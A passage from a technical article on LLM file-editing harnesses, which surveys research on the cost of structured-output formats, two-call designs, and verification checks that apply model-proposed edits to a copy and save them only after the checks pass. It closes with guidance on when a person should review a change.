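A harness can also drop unknown fields, as Claude Code does, without the provider's support. This would have made the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected work, since their replacement text was correct. But an extra field can carry meaning. If a model adds `replace_all` to change every occurrence of a name, a harness that ignores the field may change only one. Pi rejects the call instead, which requires another call to the model but reveals the mismatch before the file changes. Strict mode avoids that extra call, but it also prevents the model from adding its own fields, so the tool's schema must include a way to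 request each kind of edit the tool supports.

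## Solving the task first and formatting the answer afterwards

A strict tool schema enforces the format of a model's edit but doesn't help the model choose the right edit. Writing in the required format may even make the choice worse, because the model has to solve the problem and produce valid syntax at the same time. Several research groups have measured this effect, and most of them recommend letting the model work out the answer in ordinary prose before formatting it.

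### The format tax

Lee and colleagues call this cost the format tax and define it as

    format tax = performance in free-form text − performance under a format

A format such as JSON only changes how an answer is presented, so in principle the tax should be zero. In April 2026 they tested this on six small and medium-sized open models and four closed ones. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and open-ended writing, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. To find out where any loss arose, they compared three conditions:

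1. The prompt contains only the task, and the model answers freely.
2. The prompt also requests the format, with its grammar and two examples, but the model can still generate any token.
3. The prompt stays the same, and constrained decoding enforces the grammar.

Requesting the format accounts for the drop in accuracy from the first condition to the second, and adding the constraint accounts for the further drop in the third. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved 84.4% of the mathematics problems when answering freely, 79.1% when the prompt requested JSON, and 74.6% when the constraint was added. Correct answers counted even if the format was wrong, so a stray code fence did not lower the score.

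Requesting a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points across the open models and the three reasoning tasks, and constrained decoding lowered it by 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the request alone produced one. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but the answers in them were no more accurate.

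Lee and colleagues think that asking for a specific format makes models shorten or rearrange their visible working. Formatted answers were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of cases. Right answers most often became wrong when the format made the answer much shorter or much longer.

Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no points on average from the formatting request, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. But GPT-5.4 nano had trouble with constraints in formats other than JSON. Constrained decoding for XML cut its mathematics score by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Its training for structured output had probably concentrated on JSON. A developer who writes a custom YAML grammar should therefore test that grammar, even if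 the model handles constrained JSON well.

### Disagreement over the size and source of the tax

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found much less evidence that structured formats harm reasoning. They gave GPT-4o eight reasoning tasks in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML, and reported no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which were 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two levels of statistical significance. The format made a difference in three of the 24 combinations. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, while YAML lowered accuracy on a coding task and raised it on a letter puzzle. Some of the tests could only have detected large effects, since even a rise from 25% to 33% on one task was not statistically significant. The reasoning model o3 was consistently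 less sensitive to format than GPT-4o, and small models were more sensitive.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, agree with Lee and colleagues that the request causes most of the loss. They also give a proof that the constraint is harmless under certain conditions. Let x be the prompt, R a finished piece of reasoning and Y* the right answer. At each token of Y*, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that the grammar allows, and let Z be the product of these sums. Then

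    P(Y* | x, R, with constraint) = P(Y* | x, R) / Z, where 0 < Z ≤ 1

so a constraint that permits the right answer can never make it less likely. It can still make a wrong answer more likely, as it did with `web-1` in the earlier example of two server names. The proof also assumes that the reasoning is already finished. If the model reasons inside a JSON field, the constraint can change the reasoning too.

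In their experiments on open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding with the same prompt. Part of the gain comes from stricter scoring, which marked an answer wrong if it didn't parse. Gemma 2-9B scored 0% on arithmetic problems when it wrote JSON without a constraint and 86.7% with one. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in broken JSON, so the constraint had less to improve in their study.

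Verma (2026) takes the opposite view in "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models*. The book also warns that every such measurement is specific to a particular model, software version and workload, so both conclusions may be right for the systems tested.

### An answer with no room for working

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 hard competition math problems, varied how the model had to answer, and reported a loss of 50 points.

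| Required form | Correct | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with working | 60% | 752 |
| Any valid JSON | 51% | 436 |
| JSON with a long, nested schema | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

A forced function call requires the model to submit its answer as the arguments of a tool. In practice, GPT-4o-mini wrote the arguments without any working before them. When the call was optional, it made one on 8 of the 100 problems, and its accuracy was 57%. The 10% is therefore mostly due to the missing working rather than to JSON syntax.

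A JSON answer can include the model's reasoning if the schema has a field for it. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with a schema that had only an answer field and 58.7% when a reasoning field came first, slightly above its free-text score. The logical reasoning system in *Prove What You Can* (2026) begins each part of its JSON with a free-text reasoning field, and its accuracy was about the same as with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

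This could matter for an edit tool like Pi's, which has no field for reasoning. If a harness forces a model without a reasoning trace to call such a tool immediately, the model has to decide what to change while writing the edit.

### Spare capacity as an explanation

Fan argues that keeping track of brackets, field order and quotation marks competes with solving the problem, so formats hurt models that are already near their limits. To control for prompt length, Fan tested a detailed prose prompt that requested the same sections as the long schema. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% with a short prompt, 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% with JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in all three cases.

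The result for Sonnet may be unreliable. When Fan later repeated a test of the long schema, Sonnet's accuracy was 60% and 63%, compared with 93% originally. Fan attributes the drop to changes on the provider's servers, but Sonnet's other results stayed stable.

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests but lost 36 points in Fan's, mostly because Fan set a lower token limit. At Fan's limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of Haiku's JSON answers were cut off. At 8,192 tokens, the limit Lee and colleagues used, only 2% were cut off, and accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, compared with 88.7% in free text. Fan's harder problems and much longer schema could explain the rest of the difference. Truncation can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o-mini never ran out of tokens and a higher limit barely helped it.

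Both explanations attribute the harm to making a model write formatted text before it has finished reasoning. Lee and colleagues treat the newer closed models as evidence that the harm can disappear, while Fan expects it to affect any model on a hard enough task. Fan's evidence is that Claude Opus 4.7's score on 133 competition problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it answered in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance.

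Spare capacity is also hard to measure independently. Haiku and Sonnet were about equally accurate in free text, yet only Haiku lost accuracy in Fan's main test. Fan notes that on problems both models solved, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665, which may mean that Sonnet had more spare capacity. Among Lee and colleagues' open models, the effect did not consistently shrink with size either, since format requests hurt performance more in Qwen3-32B than in the much smaller SmolLM3-3B.

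### A second call or a reasoning trace

Lee and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, the model answers a prompt that doesn't mention a format, and a second call rewrites the answer in the format. In the other, the model gets the format request in a single call but writes a reasoning trace before its formatted answer.

On the reasoning tasks, both remedies recovered most of the loss. Compared with formatting in one call without a trace, the second call significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened 2, while the trace improved 43 and worsened 11. Some of those 11 declines may not be due to formatting, because a trace can change accuracy even when no format is involved. For example, OLMo 3 7B fell from 69.3% to 51.7% on free-form logic puzzles when it reasoned first.

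The remedies differed more clearly when the models wrote documents in LaTeX. A language model scored the writing, and the results for four of the five models were as follows.

| Model | Free text | LaTeX, one call | LaTeX, second call | Free text after a trace | LaTeX after a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.7 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 56.6 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.5 | 37.8 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 42.3 |
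| SmolLM3-3B | 32.4 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 35.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.7 | 56.9 | 60.2 | 71.1 | 63.2 |

The second call recovered at least half of the loss for three of these models. A trace raised some of the scores, but the gap between free text and LaTeX stayed about the same. Removing the markup before scoring made little difference, so the prose itself was worse. One likely reason is that a model can work out the answer to a puzzle in its trace, but still has to compose most of a long document as it writes the LaTeX.

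Using a second call to format the answer nearly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues instead let the model reason freely and then switched it to constrained decoding within the same call. This added fewer than 15 tokens and was more accurate than a second call for all nine models tested on arithmetic problems. With either method, the token limit has to leave room for the answer. In one of Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B used all 256 tokens it was allowed on its reasoning trace and wrote no answer.

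### One call to decide and one to write the edit

Suppose config.yaml now describes two servers:

    proxy:
      port: 8080
    app:
      port: 8080

The user writes that visitors should reach the site over HTTPS on the standard port, and that the application behind the proxy should stay as it is. The first call receives the file and the request, with no schema, and answers in prose:

    Only the proxy faces visitors. Change its port from
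    8080 to 443. Leave the app's port alone.

The second call receives this decision, the file and the schema of the edit tool, and writes:

    {
      "path": "config.yaml",
      "edits": [
        {
          "oldText": "proxy:\n  port: 8080",
          "newText": "proxy:\n  port: 443"
        }
      ]
    }

Constrained decoding can be limited to the second call, so it can't interfere with the first call's reasoning. The second call can also use a smaller model. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with AI agents, uses GPT-4.1 mini by default to turn another model's plain text into JSON.

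The drawback is that the second call can change the decision. If it writes `app` in place of `proxy`, or 8443 in place of 443, the edit still satisfies the schema and the quoted text still matches the file. The chance of a right edit is

    P(right edit) = P(right decision) × P(second call keeps it)
                  + P(wrong decision) × P(second call corrects it)

Suppose a single call gets 90% of edits right, while a first call that can answer in any format gets 94% of decisions right. If the second call, which formats the answer, never corrects a mistake, it has to preserve more than 0.90 / 0.94, or about 96%, of the right decisions for two calls to be more accurate than one.

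Lee and colleagues' detailed results suggest that a formatting call sometimes does more than format the answer. On science questions, Qwen3-8B was about 7 points more accurate after the second call than in its free-form answers. The second call may have solved some questions again or made some answers easier for the scorer to extract. In one LaTeX test on logic puzzles, the model's accuracy was 36 points lower after the second call than in free text, but this loss disappeared when the prompt included examples. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) studied second calls that review a draft and found that, on multiple-choice questions, outcomes changed mostly because the model solved the question again.

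If the second call didn't see the original request, it would have less to solve again, but it might also lack information it needs. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split mathematics problems across four calls. Gemma 3 12B solved 79.5% of the problems in one call, but only 15.0% when each later call received just the previous call's output. Giving every call the original problem raised the four-call score to 55.5%. Similarly, if the first call wrote only "change the port from 8080 to 443", the second call would have to guess which server in config.yaml to change.

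Lee and colleagues, Fan, and Nguyen and colleagues all measured new answers or documents rather than edits to existing files, so none of them tested whether a second call leaves the rest of a file unchanged. The closest evidence comes from *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), which used models to remove patients' identifying details from clinical notes. When a second call freely rewrote the notes, the number of false detections in the same 100 notes ranged from 532 to 1,524 over three runs, mainly because the call changed the surrounding text. Having the second call return a structured list of replacements eliminated this problem.

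An ordinary program can sometimes do the second step instead of a model. In *LLM StructCore* (2026), a model summarises a clinical note as a JSON object with nine fields, and a program converts the summary into the final format. For config.yaml, the first call could end its reasoning with three short fields for the server, the setting and the new value. A program could then write the edit with no risk of changing the decision, though it would also apply a wrong decision.

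## Small edits that must pass a check before they are saved

When a program writes the edit, the model can't damage the rest of the file by generating it again, but it can still propose a bad change. A harness can keep such a change out of the file by working in four steps:

1. The model proposes one bounded change, such as a new value for one field or new text for a few lines.
2. A program applies the change to a copy of the file.
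3. Other programs check the copy.
4. If every check passes, the harness replaces the original with the copy. Otherwise it discards the copy and keeps the original.

Databases have long used transactions to handle changes in a similar way. The basic tools that did not help in the DELEGATE-52 experiment had no such check between the model's output and the saved file.

### At most 40 lines of a manuscript

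*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) applies this arrangement to research papers that a model has drafted in LaTeX. The model receives the paper with numbered lines and replies with one command, such as EDIT 11 11, followed by the replacement text for line 11. Each edit can replace at most 40 lines.

PatchWrite (August 2026) then runs two checks on a copy of the paper. The first compiles the paper and searches the compiler's log for serious errors, because LaTeX can produce a PDF even after a syntax error. The second verifies that every citation has an entry in the paper's records and every experimental number appears in a log of results.

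For a stress test, Yang wrote 24 short articles and damaged each in eight ways, for example with an invented citation, a wrong accuracy figure or an unclosed formula. That made 192 damaged articles. Each also contained the sentence "The encoder uses 12 layers", which a repair should leave alone. PatchWrite preserved that detail in all 192 cases, while rewriting the whole block preserved it in none.

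However, Yang prepared these edits in advance instead of having a model propose them, and the prepared rewrite always changed 12 layers to 16. The rise from 0.00 to 1.00 was therefore built into the test, as Yang acknowledges, and does not measure how often a real rewrite changes an unrelated number. The test does show that the checks work as designed. PatchWrite rejected all 192 edits that contained a deliberate LaTeX error. With the second check switched off, it accepted all 192 edits that added an invented citation.

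Yang then asked two models to propose the repairs themselves. PatchWrite accepted 75% of the edits from Qwen3.7-plus. All 48 failures occurred because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the command format does not allow. After Yang told the model to turn such lines into comments, acceptance rose to 100%. Kimi K2.6, tested with the improved prompt, reached 87.5%, and almost all its failures had a different cause.

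In Qwen's first run, the sentence about the encoder stayed unchanged in 136 of the 144 accepted edits. The other eight appear to be repairs that kept the number 12 but typeset it as mathematics, so probably none changed a fact. One accepted edit did introduce an error by replacing an invented citation with a real one from the same bibliography that belonged to a different claim. The edit passed the check because the new citation existed.

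Yang and a friend also compared 16 pairs of PDFs from the stress test without knowing which method had produced which. They judged which paper was readier for submission if experimental facts must not change, and chose PatchWrite's version in all 16 pairs. Every rewritten version contained the planned change from 12 layers to 16, so the result mainly confirms that the two readers noticed that change. They rated the versions equally for repairing the original fault.

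After an edit is rejected, PatchWrite rewrites the whole section to make sure that the job finishes. This brings back the risk that the tool was meant to remove. Keeping the old file and reporting the failure would be safer.

### Planted faults in edits by real models

RevGuard, the LaTeX harness that saves only approved previews, provides stronger evidence because models proposed all the edits. Before a model starts, RevGuard sets a contract that specifies the current version of the document, the files that may change, the maximum number of changed lines and the passages that must remain. For a request to change a paper's title, one contract allowed at most two changed lines in one file and protected the author's name and two section labels.

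Chen and colleagues planted faults while the edits were in progress, such as the removal of a protected passage. They compared several methods on 30 tasks, using GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as editors. The main results were:

| Method | Requests completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Model rewrites the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Model replaces a passage, no contract | 46 of 180 | 132 |
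| Git merges the model's edit | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract written by a model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract also reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git reported no conflicts in the 176 merges it attempted. It handled all 36 cases in which the document had only changed elsewhere in the meantime, but it saved most of the other faults because it has no record of what the user allowed.

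The contracts test for the kinds of faults that were planted, so the zeros don't mean that no error can get through. In a later test, a model was supposed to change a section heading but changed the same words in a comment above it. The edit affected two lines and left every protected passage intact, so RevGuard accepted it.

### Office files that open but fail the request

One correction to an office file may require changes in several places. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) introduced OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 editing tasks for spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. Each task specifies what must change and what must stay the same.

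In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January 2024 as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the approved figure is 20,075,477. The model must correct the workbook, a chart in a presentation and the conclusions that depend on the figure, without changing the raw records or the figures for other months and states.

OfficeEditBench accepts a result only if every check passes. If cᵢ is 1 when check i passes and 0 when it fails, then

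    accepted = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

so a single failure makes the product zero. The acceptance rates in September 2026 were as follows.

| Product | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | 86% | 53% | 0% |
| Doubao | 58% | 50% | 0% |
| Codex | 84% | 63% | 0% |

These rates are for products that handled retries and answer selection differently, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the models behind them. The records label Codex's model as gpt-6-sol.

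The easy tasks involve a local change to one file, while the hard ones involve a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document together, with approvals and evidence that the model has to interpret. The products returned readable files in 46 to 50 of the 50 hard tasks, but none of the results met all the requirements. This is partly because a result must pass every check, and small chances of failure add up over dozens of checks. But no product made all the required changes in any hard task, so strict rules about what to preserve do not fully explain the failures.

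The most common preservation failure in the hard tasks was changing document text outside the permitted part. This happened in 34 of 46 readable results from WorkBuddy, 45 of 50 from Doubao and 49 of 49 from Codex. Changes to other spreadsheet cells or formulas were nearly as common, with 33 cases from WorkBuddy, 44 from Doubao and 35 from Codex.

Some failures would be hard to notice by looking at the result. Codex made the requested change in all 50 easy tasks but failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet had become visible. In a medium task, WorkBuddy apparently replaced an AVERAGE formula with its current result, which was correct but would no longer update when the source data changed. *DocOps* (2026), another benchmark, found similar damage to formulas, validation rules and protected content after edits that looked plausible.

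The checker makes mistakes too. It rejected a Codex chart that had the exact approved figure, because the expected answer had been rounded. Nobody has independently reviewed its verdicts, so the true acceptance rates may be somewhat higher or lower.

### Listing what changed

Much of this damage would show up in a complete list of differences between the old file and the new one. *ACE* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that produces such a list for slide decks. Each slide and each object on it has an identifier that survives editing, so the program can match an object with its earlier version even if it has moved. The program then lists what the model added, removed or modified. It ignores tiny differences, such as a font size change of less than 1%.

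ACE gives this list to a language model, which scores how well the changes carry out the instruction. If the score is below 4 out of 5, the model's criticism becomes the next instruction, for up to three rounds. Of 18 decks that needed more than one round, 13 improved and three got worse. Reverting to the earlier version whenever the score fell would have prevented all three declines. When the model and a majority of human raters each had a preference between two results, they agreed 80% of the time on which followed the instruction better.

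A judge of this kind is useful for design, where many results are acceptable. For a file of prices, an ordinary program can apply a fixed rule instead:

    function check_edit(old_text, new_text, permitted):
        old = parse(old_text)
        new = parse(new_text)
        if either text does not parse:
            reject
        if any record has a missing or repeated identifier:
            reject

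        differences = empty list
        for each identifier in old or new:
            if it is only in old:
                add (identifier, "removed") to differences
            else if it is only in new:
                add (identifier, "added") to differences
            else:
                for each field in either version of the record:
                    if the two values differ:
                        add (identifier, field) to differences

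        if differences is empty:
            reject, because nothing has changed
        if any difference is not in permitted:
            reject and report it
        accept

The test for an empty list matters because an untouched file would pass a check that only looks for unwanted changes. OfficeEditBench's checker, for example, gives unchanged files full marks for preservation and none for the required changes.

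Matching by identifier instead of line number also matters, as Davineni (2026) showed in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* by testing edits to settings for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. Several services in one file can have the same line, such as `cpu: 100m`, so the same edit can be right for one service and wrong for another. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its edits as unified diffs, the standard program GNU patch applied 96% of them, but 14% of all the diffs produced a wrong result without an error message. Davineni's checker detected these by matching services by name. A manual review of 30 of the checker's verdicts agreed with all of them.

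### A price file with five records

Suppose a shop keeps its prices in this constructed file:

    id,product,size,price
    K101,Kettle,1.0 L,24.00
    K102,Kettle,1.7 L,29.00
    T201,Toaster,2 slots,32.00
    T202,Toaster,4 slots,45.00
    B301,Blender,1.5 L,58.00

The manager wants the large kettle to cost 31.00, and selects K102 on a form before the model starts. The harness therefore permits only one difference, `(K102, price)`. If the model changes the price of K101 instead, the check finds `(K101, price)`, which isn't permitted, and rejects the edit.

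Now suppose the manager only writes "put the large kettle up to 31" and the model has to find the record. It picks K101, and the harness turns that choice into the permission `(K101, price)`. The model then changes K101 to 31.00. The only difference is the permitted one, so the check accepts the edit, and the shop sells the small kettle at the wrong price. Here are the verdicts for four possible edits:

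| Edit | Manager chose K102 in advance | Model chose the record |
|---|---|---|
| K102 becomes 31.00 | accepted | accepted |
| K101 becomes 31.00 | rejected | accepted |
| K102 becomes 31.00 and T202 disappears | rejected | rejected |
| K102 becomes 13.00 | accepted | accepted |

In both columns, the check prevents damage to other records. It can detect a misidentification only if something other than the model sets the permission. It also misses the wrong price in the last row because it tests which fields changed, not their new values. A rule that limits price changes to 20%, for example, would catch that error.

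Agents choose the wrong record often enough to matter. In a controlled test, *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) found that agents acted on the wrong record in 24–26% of runs, though they always picked the right tool. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, reports that 60% of database update failures involved the wrong record or a wrong value. A typical mistake was confusing two records with similar names.

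A better search can help before the edit begins. According to *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), many agents write to the one record they can see when a search hides a second match, and they do so less often when the search shows every match. For the price file, the harness could search for "kettle", find two records, and ask the manager to choose. The manager's choice would then determine which record the model is allowed to edit.

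### Edits based on an outdated version

The check also needs to compare the new file with the current one, which may have changed since the model read it. Suppose the model reads the price file, and a colleague then lowers the blender's price to 55.00. Working from its earlier copy, the model returns a whole file with K102 at 31.00 and the blender at 58.00. The new file differs from that copy only by the permitted change, so a check against the copy would let it through, and saving it would undo the colleague's work. A check against the current file finds the second difference and rejects the new file.

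*Cassette-Editor* (Zeng and Zhong, 2026) prevents this problem earlier. Its video editor requires an agent to read the current version of a project before changing it. If the project has changed since then, the editor refuses the edit until the agent reads the project again. Otherwise, it applies the edit to a copy, checks it against 110 rules, and saves it as one step that the user can undo. A harness for text files could detect such changes by storing a fingerprint of the file when the model reads it and comparing that with the file's fingerprint just before saving.

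With GPT-6 Luna, the full editor completed 92 of 93 trials, compared with 48 of 93 for a version with basic tools. The basic version lacked several kinds of support, and no experiment removed only the version check, so the check's contribution is unknown. The evidence is better for the rules and their automatic repairs. When Zeng and Zhong switched many of them off, success fell from 46 to 10 of 48 trials on requests where missing font characters or short footage could cause problems. The scoring measured whether the agent completed its tasks, but not whether it made unrequested changes elsewhere in the project.

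### Dividing the task

All these methods need someone to define which changes a request allows, and limits that are too tight can block a good edit. RevGuard completed 46 of 48 tasks with model-written contracts and 44 with handwritten ones. In one case, a contract for changing a paper's title also protected the line containing the old title, so the model refused to make the change.

Dividing the work between a model and a program is simplest when the request changes one existing value. In Davineni's system, the model supplies only the name of the service, the field and the new value. A program then replaces only the characters of the old value, which leaves comments and layout untouched. In tests, the program received the right instruction each time and made all 415 edits correctly. This confirms that it applies changes faithfully, but the tests didn't measure how well a model chooses them.

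When Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the whole file instead, it was right in 405 of 415 runs. The ten failures affected six of the 83 tasks, and the model got all six right in other runs, so one successful run would not have shown that the model could do a task reliably. About 80 of the 83 tasks came from a single file, so the failure rate may differ elsewhere. Rewriting also took about 9,300 tokens per edit, compared with 50–150 for naming the change.

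This approach does not suit large restructuring. Splitting Hack Club's ledger into files by expense category moves every transaction, so a list of permitted fields would have to include nearly everything. A different check could require each transaction to appear in exactly one new file with its date and amounts unchanged. That would catch lost and altered payments, but not payments filed under the wrong category, such as a train journey under food. Davineni's program can't add a new section to a settings file, and PatchWrite's limit of 40 lines rules out reorganising a long chapter in one edit.

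A small request can also need changes in many places. If the permission for the California correction covered only the workbook, the harness would reject a complete edit and accept one that left the chart wrong. Whoever sets the permission therefore has to know what depends on the value.

A check covers only what its author wrote it to test. The price check compares parsed records, so it ignores row order. A version for YAML would also miss deleted comments. A spreadsheet check that compares only displayed numbers accepts a formula that has become a constant. Davineni found a similar gap in the editing program itself, which should refuse any target it can't identify safely. YAML lets one setting reuse a value defined elsewhere. When the target was such a setting, the program edited the original definition instead of refusing.

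### When a person has to review the change

A person should review an edit when the request could describe more than one record, or when the new value depends on the model's judgement or memory. A database lookup may replace the review for a fact such as a page number. Review is also necessary when an edit needs wider permission than it started with, because the limits would be pointless if a model could approve its own exceptions. Review is worth the time when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with a payment or a published price.

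Small edits are easier for a person to review. In Davineni's system, a reviewer has to approve every change before it takes effect, and sees one old line and one new line. When the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash rewrote the whole file, the list of changes averaged 921 lines, and a reviewer could easily miss a wrong value among them.

The reviewer also needs enough context to notice when an edit changes the wrong record. "K101, price: 24.00 to 31.00" looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't remember the product codes. If the screen also shows "Kettle, 1.0 L" beside the manager's request for the large kettle, the reviewer can see the mistake.
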